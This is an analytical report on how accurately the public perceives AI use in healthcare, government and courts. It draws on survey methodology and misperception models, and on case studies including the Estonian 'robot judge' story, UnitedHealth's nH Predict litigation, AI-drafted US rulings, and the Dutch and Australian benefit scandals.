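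"Often" has no fixed meaning, so it's hard to call these beliefs right or wrong, but the available records suggest that people are more likely to underestimate how much institutions use AI than to overestimate it. In the US, 77% of hospitals used some generative AI in 2025. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, reports a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including four of the six above. More than 70% of them used AI, but only 18% said governments use it effectively. Google sponsored the survey, and a public servant who has tried a chatbot may count as a user, so the 70% figure doesn't show that agencies use AI in most of their work.

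The Reuters Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the six-country survey, concludes that people judge others' use of generative AI quite well. Its evidence is that 36% of respondents thought ordinary people use it "always" or "often", and 34% had used it themselves in the past week. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure is the share of people who hold an opinion and the second is the share who use AI. Even if every respondent had known that exactly 34% of people use AI each week, some would have called that "often" and others "sometimes", so the share answering "always" or "often" could have been almost any number.

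### Courts

No survey with a random sample of the public appears to have asked people how widely they think courts use AI. The 12 groups in the six-country survey didn't include judges; the closest was law enforcement. It is therefore unknown whether most people overestimate or underestimate courts' use of AI, or have no idea. No good survey supports the notion that much of the public imagines robot judges, though it may be true.

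The most relevant poll comes from Kolmogorov Law, a litigation firm in Irvine, California, which surveyed 400 adults aged 25 and over through the online platform Pollfish on 17 April 2026. The firm's *New survey finds 73% of Californians unaware courts use AI* (2026) reports that 73% did not know California courts were using AI software to help judges summarise filings and draft tentative rulings.

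These answers are hard to mark as right or wrong because the poll stated as fact something that the records only partly support. A few judges in Los Angeles were testing such software, perhaps only on old motions. A Californian who had followed the story closely might reasonably have hesitated to say yes. The 73% may be unaware of something that has barely begun, and some of the 27% may think AI drafting is more routine than it is.

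The poll also found that people who had been involved in a California lawsuit were no more aware than anyone else. It included only about 138 such people, so their result has a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points, and the poll could have missed a modest difference. The finding is still plausible, because going through a lawsuit would teach a litigant little about software that a judge's staff use in private.

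Hollenbeck (2026), in *Survey*, reports a YouGov poll of 1,140 US adults on 3 February 2026, in which 61% said they didn't know how AI currently supports judges or court officials. Rev, which sells AI transcription and document tools to lawyers, paid for the poll. The poll has a better sample than the Californian one but is even weaker evidence of how common people think AI is in courts, since someone can believe that courts use AI everywhere and still not know how.

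### Where underestimates, overestimates and uncertainty dominate

The table lists the main surveys alongside the best record of actual use. The last column gives the most common state of belief where the surveys allow a judgment.

| Institution | Main result | Recorded use | Commonest state of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| US healthcare, all adults | 46% not sure, 37% no, 16% yes | 28% of physicians document with AI | Not sure, then underestimates |
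| US healthcare, aged 50 and over | About 60% don't know, 19% yes | 28% of physicians document with AI | Not sure |
| UK healthcare as a whole | 55% no or not sure | In use | Underestimates and not sure, combined |
| UK benefit checks | 82% had not heard of them | In use | No belief |
| UK police facial recognition | 90% had heard of it | In use | Awareness, with prevalence unmeasured |
| Government, six countries | 24% don't know, 25% "sometimes", 25% "often" | Over 70% of public servants in a ten-country survey use AI | Mixed, possibly underestimates |
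| California courts | 73% unaware of AI drafting | Small tests | Unclear |

Uncertainty is the most common result, and underestimates are clearest in US healthcare. Overestimates don't dominate in any row, but the surveys were unlikely to find them. Most asked whether people had heard of AI use, and someone who has heard of it may still think it far more common than it is. The six-country survey could have revealed overestimates only if there were a record of how "often" police officers or officials use generative AI to compare with its answers. At most, the evidence shows that overestimates are not the usual mistake about healthcare, and it leaves the question open for courts.

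On Kuklinski and colleagues' account, it should be fairly easy to inform so many uncertain people, but a recent survey makes this look a little less easy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 US adults surveyed between 5 July and 1 August 2026 said they understand the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and on average got 48% right. Daily users were much more confident, with 82% saying they understand the basics, but scored only 49%.

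The Rutgers questions weren't about institutions, and the online sample wasn't random. But if people's confidence grows faster than their knowledge as more of them use chatbots, some who now answer "not sure" could later give wrong answers with confidence.

### Attitudes to institutional AI

People's opinions of AI in an institution are separate from their beliefs about whether the institution uses it. In the UK, 59% of adults were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, but only 18% had heard of it. At least 41% of adults were therefore concerned about a use they had not heard of before the survey. Concern had risen from 44% in 2022/23 without a matching rise in awareness, so the increase does not show that more people think benefit offices use AI.

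Attitudes and beliefs are especially easy to confuse with courts, where there are more polls of attitudes than of beliefs. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) surveyed 1,000 registered US voters online between 12 and 16 November 2025. Its *State of the State Courts* (2025) reports that a majority thought AI would do the courts more harm than good, which NCSC connects with news of fake evidence and invented citations. Voters may well have had that news in mind, but the result doesn't show whether they thought judges were already using AI. In the same poll, 62% had a great deal of trust or some trust in state courts, almost unchanged from a year earlier, so pessimism about AI hadn't yet damaged trust in the courts.

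People object most to AI that makes decisions about individuals. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide, without human supervision, who gets parole or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% would rule out AI altogether for such decisions, although 26% would let it assist with parole.

Hollenbeck reports a similar pattern in the YouGov poll. While 51% of respondents would let AI handle court scheduling, only 10% supported each of two other uses, recommending the length of a prison sentence and predicting reoffending. Kentucky and Pennsylvania already use risk assessment algorithms to guide sentencing. Some people who oppose using AI this way probably live in states that have adopted a version of it, though whether these algorithms count as AI depends on the definition.

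Older Americans are similarly more comfortable with AI in paperwork than in medical judgments. AARP found in 2026 that 53% were comfortable with an AI scribe, 38% with AI assisting a diagnosis or treatment recommendation, and 30% with AI deciding on prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer may require before treatment. In 2024, about half were comfortable with their primary care provider using AI as an input to a diagnosis. The two surveys were worded differently, but older adults may have become less comfortable with AI while more of them came to believe that their doctors use it.

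Public support for AI may depend as much on human oversight as on the task. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 86% saw AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan as beneficial. In Appian's poll, only 40% were comfortable with AI analysing NHS scans, but that question came from a set about AI making decisions without human oversight. Among public sector workers, 56% supported the same use. They were also more comfortable than citizens with AI choosing which cases to check for tax or benefits compliance (67% against 40%). Public sector workers who assume that citizens share their views may therefore overestimate public support.

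Large majorities want institutions to tell them about their use of AI, including many people who don't know whether it is already in use. Yam and colleagues found that 72% of US adults thought it extremely or very important for a healthcare provider to tell them about its use of AI. 81% wanted to know if AI helped to make a diagnosis, and 56% wanted to know if it was used to schedule an appointment. About half (53%) felt they had little or no say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. In the Californian poll, 91% said courts should have to tell the parties when AI helped to prepare a ruling.

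In a Censuswide survey, 48% of respondents said they would trust their healthcare provider less if they discovered afterwards that the provider had used AI in their diagnosis, and 34% said they would trust the provider less if told in advance. Respondents were imagining the situation and may react differently if it happens.

The broadest survey about AI in government was run in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things with AI, including lower costs, fair treatment and human control of critical decisions. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 35% were not confident about any of them. Confidence was highest for services that fit people's needs better (43%) and lowest for protecting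 personal information (32%).

Up to a quarter of people chose the middle of the scale or said they didn't know, which the OECD takes as a sign that many lack information. That seems fair for the roughly one in ten who said "don't know". The middle is harder to interpret, since someone who knows a lot about government software could easily choose it too. The OECD also found that people who know more about AI tend to be more optimistic about how governments will use it, but this may be because enthusiasts read more about AI.

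Attitudes may also affect beliefs. Simon and colleagues asked whether journalists "always" or "often" check AI output before publishing it. Among people who strongly trust the news, 57% said they do, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. Few respondents in either group can have been inside a newsroom, so many were probably answering partly from how much they trust journalists. The same could happen when a survey asks whether judges check what their software writes. If many of a court's users distrust it, they might believe the worst about its AI whatever the court's records show.

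## What the survey answers can and cannot show

A difference between survey answers and records is a misperception only if both measure the same thing and the answers reflect what people believe. Few of the available comparisons meet both conditions.

### Doctors, patients and appointments

Sixteen percent of adults think a provider has used AI in their care, while 81% of physicians use AI or know of its use in their practice. The difference between these figures means very little, because the first is a share of the public and the second a share of physicians.

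In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people with ten doctors, eight of the doctors use AI to summarise research, each in the care of 20 patients a year. So 80% of the doctors use AI, but it plays a part in the care of only 160 people a year, or 1.6% of the town. Surveys could therefore accurately find that 80% of doctors use AI and that 1.6% of residents say a doctor used it in their care.

The share of patients whose care involves AI can also be higher than the share of doctors who use it. Suppose that only the town's radiologist uses AI, but uses it on every scan, and that 3,000 residents have a scan that year. Then 10% of the doctors use AI, but 30% of the residents have had it in their care. The 28% of physicians who use AI for documentation is a closer match to the patients' question, because notes are about particular patients, but it is still a share of doctors.

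The six-country survey has a different problem because its question was how often each group uses generative AI. In one country, a fifth of doctors might use it for every patient, and in another, every doctor might use it for one patient in five. AI would play a part in the same share of appointments in both countries, but 20% of doctors would use it in one and 100% in the other. A respondent could reasonably call either pattern "often", so figures on how many doctors use AI cannot prove that answer wrong.

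### How the question shapes the answer

Small changes in wording can change survey results a lot. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 28% of US adults used "AI tools" at least once a week, and a Pew survey in which 57% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Only 33% in the Pew survey had ever used an AI chatbot. The two surveys also differ in other ways, but "interacting with AI" can include seeing a recommendation on a shopping site, which few people would call using a tool.

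The Californian poll about courts has a more serious flaw. Kolmogorov Law asked only whether people had been aware of AI drafting. Someone who had read about the Los Angeles tests would say yes, and so might someone who believes that software writes every ruling in the state. Someone who wrongly thinks AI decides traffic cases but has never heard about the drafting would say no. The answers can therefore show how many people were unaware of the drafting, but not how many overestimate AI use.

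The poll also reported no "unsure" share for that question, although 24% of respondents were unsure when asked whether AI-assisted rulings would be less fair. Leaving out such an option can change a result substantially. In Pew's survey, 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care and 46% were not sure. If Pew had made the unsure respondents choose and they had split evenly, the "yes" share would have been about 39%, without anyone's beliefs changing.

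### Guesses that look like beliefs

A "not sure" option removes many blind guesses, but people who give an answer may still be guessing. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, tested this by asking people the same factual questions twice, some time apart, and asking each time how certain they were. The study used five surveys on topics such as science, the economy and COVID-19.

People who first claimed to be 100% certain of a right answer gave it a probability of about 95% when asked again, while those who had claimed to be 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it only about 75%. Graham concludes that confident wrong answers are mostly "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from related things they know. Someone who has read about lawyers filing citations invented by chatbots might infer that judges use chatbots too, and feel sure of it during the interview but less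 sure later.

If most confident wrong beliefs are guesses, a plain statement of the facts from a court or hospital may correct them more easily than Kuklinski and colleagues' account implies. But Graham's questions weren't about AI in institutions, and some of the beliefs were more stable than others.

### The Gallup result

The best-known evidence that people fail to notice AI comes from a Gallup survey of 3,975 US adults from a randomly recruited panel, conducted between 26 November and 4 December 2024. Gallup (2025) published the results in January. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. But when Gallup asked about six kinds of AI-enabled product, including weather apps, streaming services and voice assistants such as Siri, 99% said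 they had used at least one in the same week.

In the survey, 36% of respondents reported using products that contain AI, so 64% did not realise that they had used it. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* mistakenly stated that 64% had reported using such products.

The 64% also includes the 14% who weren't sure, and they made no mistake. How many of the other 50% were wrong depends on what counts as AI. Gallup's definition is as broad as the one in the guidelines for US judges, and it covers every product on its list. By that definition, nearly all of the 50% were wrong, and 87% of them had used at least three of the six products. But a person who looked up tomorrow's weather could reasonably say they hadn't used AI.

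Voice assistants more clearly count as AI. Among people who said they hadn't used AI, 35% had used a voice assistant that week, which is about 18% of all adults. So between about one in six and one in two Americans wrongly denied using AI, depending on the definition.

Gallup could check its respondents' answers because they knew which apps they had opened. Patients don't know which software their hospital runs, so researchers can't check their answers by asking them to tick products on a list. Recognising AI is probably harder for patients than for phone users, and the Gallup result is at most a hint about how much harder.

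### Why guesses drift toward the middle

People overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones in almost every subject where researchers have asked them for an estimate. Even a well-designed question about how many judges or hospitals use AI would therefore produce errors that have nothing to do with AI.

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, explain the tendency to overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones as a sensible response to uncertainty. For example, about 0.07% of Americans are Cambodian American. Someone who has met hardly any may suspect that their experience is unrepresentative, because most groups they can think of are much larger, and so guess a higher figure than their experience suggests. The same reasoning lowers guesses about very large groups. Landy and colleagues call this "uncertainty-based rescaling".

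Their model assumes that people think about shares as odds, meaning the share that has a feature divided by the share that lacks it. A share of 20% has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. It also assumes that people judge odds on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 6% to 20% feels about as large as the step from 20% to 50%. A guess is then a weighted average, on that scale, of what the person perceives and a typical middle value. Written as a share, it is:

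guess = δ^(1−γ) · p^γ / [δ^(1−γ) · p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Here p is the share the person perceives, γ (gamma) is the weight they give to that perception, and δ (delta) is the odds of the middle value. People guess the share they perceive if γ is 1, and the middle value, whatever they have seen, if γ is 0.

When γ is 0.5 and the middle value is 50%, δ equals 1 and the guessed odds are the square root of the perceived odds. About 81% of US hospitals use some AI, which gives odds of 81 to 19, or 4.26. The square root is 2.06, which gives a guess of 67%. Among surveyed federal judges, 1.8% used AI to draft filed documents, which gives odds of 0.0183. The square root is 0.135, which gives a guess of 12%.

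A person with perfect information about both institutions would therefore guess 14 points too low for hospitals and more than six times too high for judges. They would seem complacent about medicine and alarmed about courts, even though they had no special belief about AI in either.

The size and direction of the errors depend on the middle value. People may expect a new technology to be fairly rare, so a middle value of 20% might be more realistic than 50%. The table keeps the weight at 0.5.

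| Recorded share | Guess if the middle value is 50% | Guess if the middle value is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% of federal judges draft filed documents with AI | 12% | 6% |
| 22.4% of federal judges use AI weekly or daily | 35% | 21% |
| 81% of hospitals use some AI | 67% | 51% |

The weight of 0.5 is also only an illustration. The Migration Policy Centre describes German survey data in which the official share of foreigners in western Germany was 10.9% and the average guess was 20.0%. With a middle value of 50%, these figures fit a weight of about 0.66, so people there relied on their perceptions somewhat more than a weight of 0.5 implies.

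The evidence for rescaling is strong for population groups. Landy and colleagues reanalysed a 2014 poll in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the share of their country that was, for example, Muslim, unemployed or over 65. The error was in the expected direction for 95 of 98 estimates, and allowing for rescaling cut the typical error from 17 percentage points to six. They had only national averages for that poll, but *The psychophysics of society* reports that rescaling also accounts for most of the error in individuals' estimates. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors for politically neutral quantities, such as the share of Americans who own a washing machine.

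Rescaling can turn an apparent overestimate into an underestimate. In all 14 countries, people overestimated the share of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight, but most of their guesses were lower than the model predicts for people who know the true figure. If the public guessed that 8% of federal judges draft filed documents with AI, the guess would be four times the recorded figure. With a weight of 0.5 and a middle value of 50%, however, it would imply a perception of about 0.8%, less than half the recorded figure. A guess of 40% would imply a perception of about 31%, which would need an explanation specific to AI or courts.

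A pull toward middle values may not fully explain why people overestimate how common something is. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that people also overestimate things that stand out, even before anyone asks them for a number. In their experiments, participants saw sets of faces that were 45% Black and estimated the share at more than 50%, which a pull toward a middle value of 50% or less can't produce. When the true share was 25%, participants also overestimated Black faces more than White ones. Kardosh and Sklar accept that both processes probably contribute. A judge caught publishing invented citations stands out far more than a hospital's billing software, so their argument gives some reason to expect extra overestimation for courts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

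Rescaling applies much less to the existing surveys, because they didn't ask for percentages. Pew's patients were reporting on their own care, and people know more about their own lives than about national percentages. According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2025), the bias is probably smaller in such reports but still present, so the 16% could be a little off.

### A survey that would settle it

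A better survey would ask about a defined task and period, for example, "Out of every 100 federal judges, how many used AI software in the past month to draft part of an order or opinion?" Judges would answer the same question about themselves in the same month, so the belief and the record would cover the same task and period. Respondents who think AI drafts everything could also say so, which the Californian question didn't allow.

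Each person would then rate their confidence. People who are unsure tend to shift toward an intermediate answer, and *Cognitive uncertainty*, a paper on economic decisions, treats self-reported uncertainty as an easily measured predictor of how far they shift. A confidence rating isn't enough by itself, because Graham's respondents often abandoned wrong answers they had called certain. Asking some of the people surveyed the same questions a few weeks later would help. So would Graham's training exercise, in which people read four short stories about someone guessing the price of petrol and learn how certain that person should be. It takes 60 to 90 seconds and made wrong answers about 40% more stable.

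The survey should also ask respondents to estimate a few percentages unrelated to AI, such as the share of adults who hold a passport. Their answers would show how strongly they pull their guesses toward the middle, and toward which value. Any error about judges that remained after adjusting for this would be better evidence of a belief about AI in courts.

Numerical answers can be hard to interpret. In *Misperception of peer beliefs reinforces inequitable gender norms among Tanzanian men*, respondents' guesses about their peers clustered around 0%, 50% and 100%, even though interviewers encouraged them to use the whole range. Some probably meant "hardly anyone" or "about half". Whether people round may still be informative. The Migration Policy Centre reports that Germans whose guesses didn't end in 0 or 5 were, as a group, remarkably accurate about the share of foreigners. A survey about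 AI could compare rounded and unrounded answers without asking extra questions.

Healthcare allows a more direct test that avoids percentages. A clinic with an AI scribe could ask patients after their appointments whether software had drafted the notes and how sure they were, then mark each answer right or wrong by checking its log of that visit. This would be harder in courts, because a judge's staff may use several tools and keep no log. A survey of judges is a weak substitute when only 22% of them reply.

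## Cases of false reports and undisclosed systems

Surveys record what people believe at one moment but seldom where the belief came from. Individual cases can show its source, because they leave dated articles, court filings and official letters. Cases can't show how common a belief is, and they rarely show why people lost trust in an institution. The software, the secrecy around it and its errors tend to become public together, so separating their effects takes experiments on how trust changes when undisclosed use is discovered.

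### The Estonian robot judge

On 25 March 2019 the US technology magazine Wired published "Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So". According to the outlets that summarised it, Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for disputes involving less than €7,000. The software would read the documents and decide the case, and the parties could appeal to a human judge.

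Other sites soon retold the story. The technology site Futurism published a summary by Tangermann, *Estonia is Building a "Robot Judge" to Help Clear Legal Backlog*. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* has almost exactly the same text. Both credit Wired, as does Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*. None of the three quotes the ministry. A careful reader looking for a second source would have found several, all apparently based on the same article.

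Press accounts also made the plan sound more definite over time. Legal Cheek still described a project in its infancy that would probably start with a pilot later in the year. On 10 April, Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court*, treated its introduction as settled. Law360 Canada's *From Estonian AI judges to robot mediators in Canada, U.K* later referred to "Estonia's pilot AI judge". The Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI*, published no earlier than December 2019, described software that the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" to hear and decide small claims, although it later calls the AI judge a proposal. What had been reported as a request to design a system was now described as a working one, but none of these articles cited new evidence from Estonia.

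The Estonian Ministry of Justice corrected the story on 16 February 2022, almost three years after Wired published it, because it had received many questions about the subject. Its statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), calls the Wired article misleading and denies that Estonia's public sector had ever had an AI judge project "or even an ambition" for one.

Other evidence supports the denial, though a ministry might well want to play down a plan to replace judges. In the Estonian courts' yearbook, a team from the software company Net Group surveyed AI in courts around the world and suggested how Estonia might begin using it, but wrote that they were "not yet talking about the automation of decision making". It would be odd to tell Estonian judges this if a robot judge had already been piloted.

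The denial also needs careful reading, because computers do produce binding court orders in Estonia. In *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*, the Estonian judge Härmand (2023) dates the semi-automatic procedure for small claims to 2006 and explains that an automatically generated payment order is a final decision that a creditor can enforce. The procedure now covers claims of up to €8,000, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), part of an Oxford University project on AI in justice systems. One department of the Pärnu County Court handles all the claims. Algorithms prepare the orders from what the parties submit, and people deal with matters such as jurisdiction and whether the documents reached the debtor. In 2022 the ministry said the department handled about half of all civil cases, and it hoped to automate the procedure further.

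The payment system probably isn't AI by CDT's test, which is whether software needed training on other data. In 2022 the ministry listed only two machine learning projects, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal details from published rulings. Wired's readers were therefore wrong about AI but close to right about automation. Anyone who concluded from the correction that Estonian courts leave every order to a human would also be wrong.

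Some foreign readers have heard of an Estonian system that doesn't exist. The Blavatnik School notes that the real court tells the parties it is using an expedited procedure, but that the official description doesn't expressly tell them the first decision is semi-automatic. Some Estonian debtors may therefore not know about the system that decided their case.

Academic papers have not always repeated the ministry's correction accurately. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025), a paper about how organisations adopt AI, cites the ministry for "the rejection of a proposed 'robot judge'" and treats this as evidence of Estonia's ethical safeguards. According to the ministry, there had been no such plan to reject. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reports the ministry's statement accurately and blames misleading news reports.

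It is unclear how many people believed the robot judge story. Härmand found 58.9 million Google results for "robot judge" in January 2023 but only 36.5 million two months later, a drop that reflects Google's estimation method more than public opinion. There is no sign that the story made Estonians trust their courts less. The main known problem it caused was a stream of questions to the ministry.

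The story may also become less false. Estonia's plan for its courts up to 2030 includes AI that manages simpler procedures and helps draft decisions in standard cases, while judges keep final responsibility. People who overestimated the courts' use of AI in 2019 could be roughly right by 2030, even if they have learned nothing new about it.

### An insurer's "90% error rate"

The Estonian story described a system that did not exist. The system in a dispute over the US insurer UnitedHealth is real, but a figure about its accuracy has been repeated without a condition needed to understand it. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded private insurance for people in Medicare, the US public programme mainly for older Americans.

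nH Predict, software owned by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two dead patients accused UnitedHealth of using it in place of doctors to refuse care. They alleged in the first paragraph that the company knew the model had "a 90% error rate".

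The estates give the basis for this figure 37 paragraphs later, where they allege, "upon information and belief", that appeals reverse over 90% of denials. Plaintiffs use that phrase for claims they believe but can't yet prove. Read literally, the allegation also contradicts the complaint's second paragraph, which puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%. If two denials in 1,000 are appealed, appeals can reverse at most two in 1,000. The 90% makes sense only as a share of appealed denials.

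News outlets varied in how carefully they reported the figure. Healthcare Dive reported that, according to the suit, over 90% of denials "were overturned following appeal". Medical Economics, also citing the suit, wrote simply that the AI "had a 90% error rate". BenefitsPRO (2023) explained in its text that the reversals came on appeal, but the article's web address reads as if the AI wrongly denied 90% of claims, which is a much stronger statement.

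Industry-wide figures show how much the missing condition matters. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests, or 7.7%. Of those denials, 11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of the appeals overturned the denial.

Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 went to appeal, and the insurer or reviewer overturned about 93. Nobody reviewed the other 885, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all of those were correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were mistaken. The data don't show that the true rate is close to the 80.7% overturned on appeal. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make that figure too high, but some are too ill to appeal, which would make it too low.

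Even a true error rate for denials wouldn't be the tool's error rate, which would also have to count the cases in which the tool's prediction led to an approval. Across the industry, overturned denials make up about 0.7% of all requests.

A high reversal rate isn't unique to nH Predict either. California Insider, citing KFF, reports that the insurers Centene and CVS Health reversed more than 90% of initial denials in 2024. In context this must also mean appealed denials, so the article leaves out the same condition, though its story doesn't involve AI. Newer figures in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* show that 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed.

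The complaint cites a KFF analysis for its 0.2% appeal rate, but that analysis covers 2021 claims in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which sell a different kind of plan from Medicare Advantage. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denied requests that were appealed in 2024 was more than 50 times as high, although the two figures cover different types of denial.

The plaintiffs kept the 90% figure in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) and added that appeals reverse over 80% of denied requests for prior authorisation. UnitedHealth Group denied the claim in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and said the 90% figure seemed to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. If so, the figure doesn't measure nH Predict.

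The tool may still have caused harm. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home in July, after two and a half weeks of physical therapy, and then rejected his appeal. If his estate is right that the decision was wrong, a count of successful appeals would not include that error.

Patients could learn little about the software from the insurer. The reason given in Lokken's notice was that further days in the facility were "not medically necessary". The plaintiffs allege that staff refused requests for nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary. The health news outlet STAT described the tool to the public in March 2023 and again on the day of the lawsuit.

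The parties dispute how far UnitedHealth relied on the tool. The plaintiffs allege that managers set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined staff who departed from the prediction. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a planning aid. The company says that its care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but only physicians may refuse it, and that those physicians don't rely on the tool. It also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates when they review whether a stay should continue. The tool could therefore affect when a patient faces a possible denial, even if a doctor makes every decision.

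The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) leaves the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions to a later stage of the case. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is better evidence of a problem than the 90% figure, though it can't separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth.

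Most of the original claims have failed because federal law overrides them. The surviving ones concern the insurer's contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case now depends largely on whether the company described its process truthfully. By September 2026 the court had not certified a class, so the suit still covered only the named patients.

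### Two withdrawn US rulings

When an institution doesn't disclose its use of AI, errors may be the only sign of it. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out that they referred to material that didn't exist. Julien Neals's opinion in New Jersey, which refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit, contained false quotations and described precedents wrongly. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education, named people who had no part in the case and misquoted the law.

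The judges confirmed only in October that AI had been used, in letters to Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Chuck Grassley, who had asked them for an explanation. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and both tightened their procedures. Wingate's corrected order kept the block on the law in place, so the AI errors did not change that outcome.

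The parties did not know about the AI when they read the rulings, and suspected it only after finding mistakes. This probably gives the public a distorted picture, because a correct ruling drafted with the same tools would have attracted no attention. For the same reason, the two cases can't be used to estimate how common such drafting is. They could be the only two, or others could have gone unnoticed.

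The effects inside the judiciary are easier to see than the effects on public trust. The office that administers the federal courts issued interim guidance at the end of July 2025, telling judges and staff to check anything AI produces and not to delegate the core work of judging to it. The two rulings were probably part of the publicity that judges mentioned in Jaitley and colleagues' survey that December. NCSC's public poll that November asked about state courts, and many respondents may never have heard of these federal rulings. The case also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of carelessness, since an intern who invented precedents without any software would have embarrassed Neals at least as much.

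### Benefit scandals in the Netherlands and Australia

The two benefit scandals did far more damage. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded full repayment over small paperwork mistakes, and many families fell deep into debt.

AI played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to select applications for staff to check, and for some years the model took account of whether the applicant was Dutch. Staff did not learn why the model had flagged an application, and parents did not know the model existed. But the authority's harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019, turned small mistakes into huge debts. Other parents came under suspicion because investigators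 had targeted their childminding agency. A fairer model would have selected different families, but the authority would still have ruined some of them financially.

A lawyer for the parents, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually exposed the scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice", and in January 2021 the government resigned. The government promised the victims at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in a discriminatory way.

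The resignation is a poor measure of public trust, because Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the general election two months later. The national algorithm register, which was partly a response to the scandal, may matter more than the resignation in the long run because it lets people look for such systems before something goes wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm without AI. From 2015 the government compared what benefit recipients had reported earning each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system divided the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

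Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat this person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero, and would issue a demand for repayment. The error comes from the assumption of steady earnings, which is wrong for the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

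Recipients knew they had received a debt notice but often didn't know how the government had calculated the debt, and they had to disprove it with old payslips. Complaints and lawsuits brought the scheme to an end. In November 2019 the government accepted in court that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful, and a year later it agreed to settle a class action. The unlawful debts came to about A$1.76 billion and affected roughly 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

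Robodebt's software followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, although people often describe the scheme as an AI scandal. An official applying the same rules by hand would have produced the same debts more slowly. A law that applied only to AI would not have covered it. The royal commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, made recommendations about automated decisions in general. It proposed that government departments should tell people on their websites when they use automated decision-making, explain in plain language how it works, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules and algorithms.

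## Experiments on AI use and perceived legitimacy

Unlike scandals, vignette experiments can isolate the effect of AI. Researchers write a short scenario, change one detail, such as whether a judge consults an AI tool, and randomly assign people to read different versions. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' ratings almost certainly comes from that detail. The weakness is that people are rating a fictional court or hospital whose decisions don't affect them.

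Experimental evidence is fairly scarce. Of the 251 works covered by *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and only 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments.

### Judges who use AI

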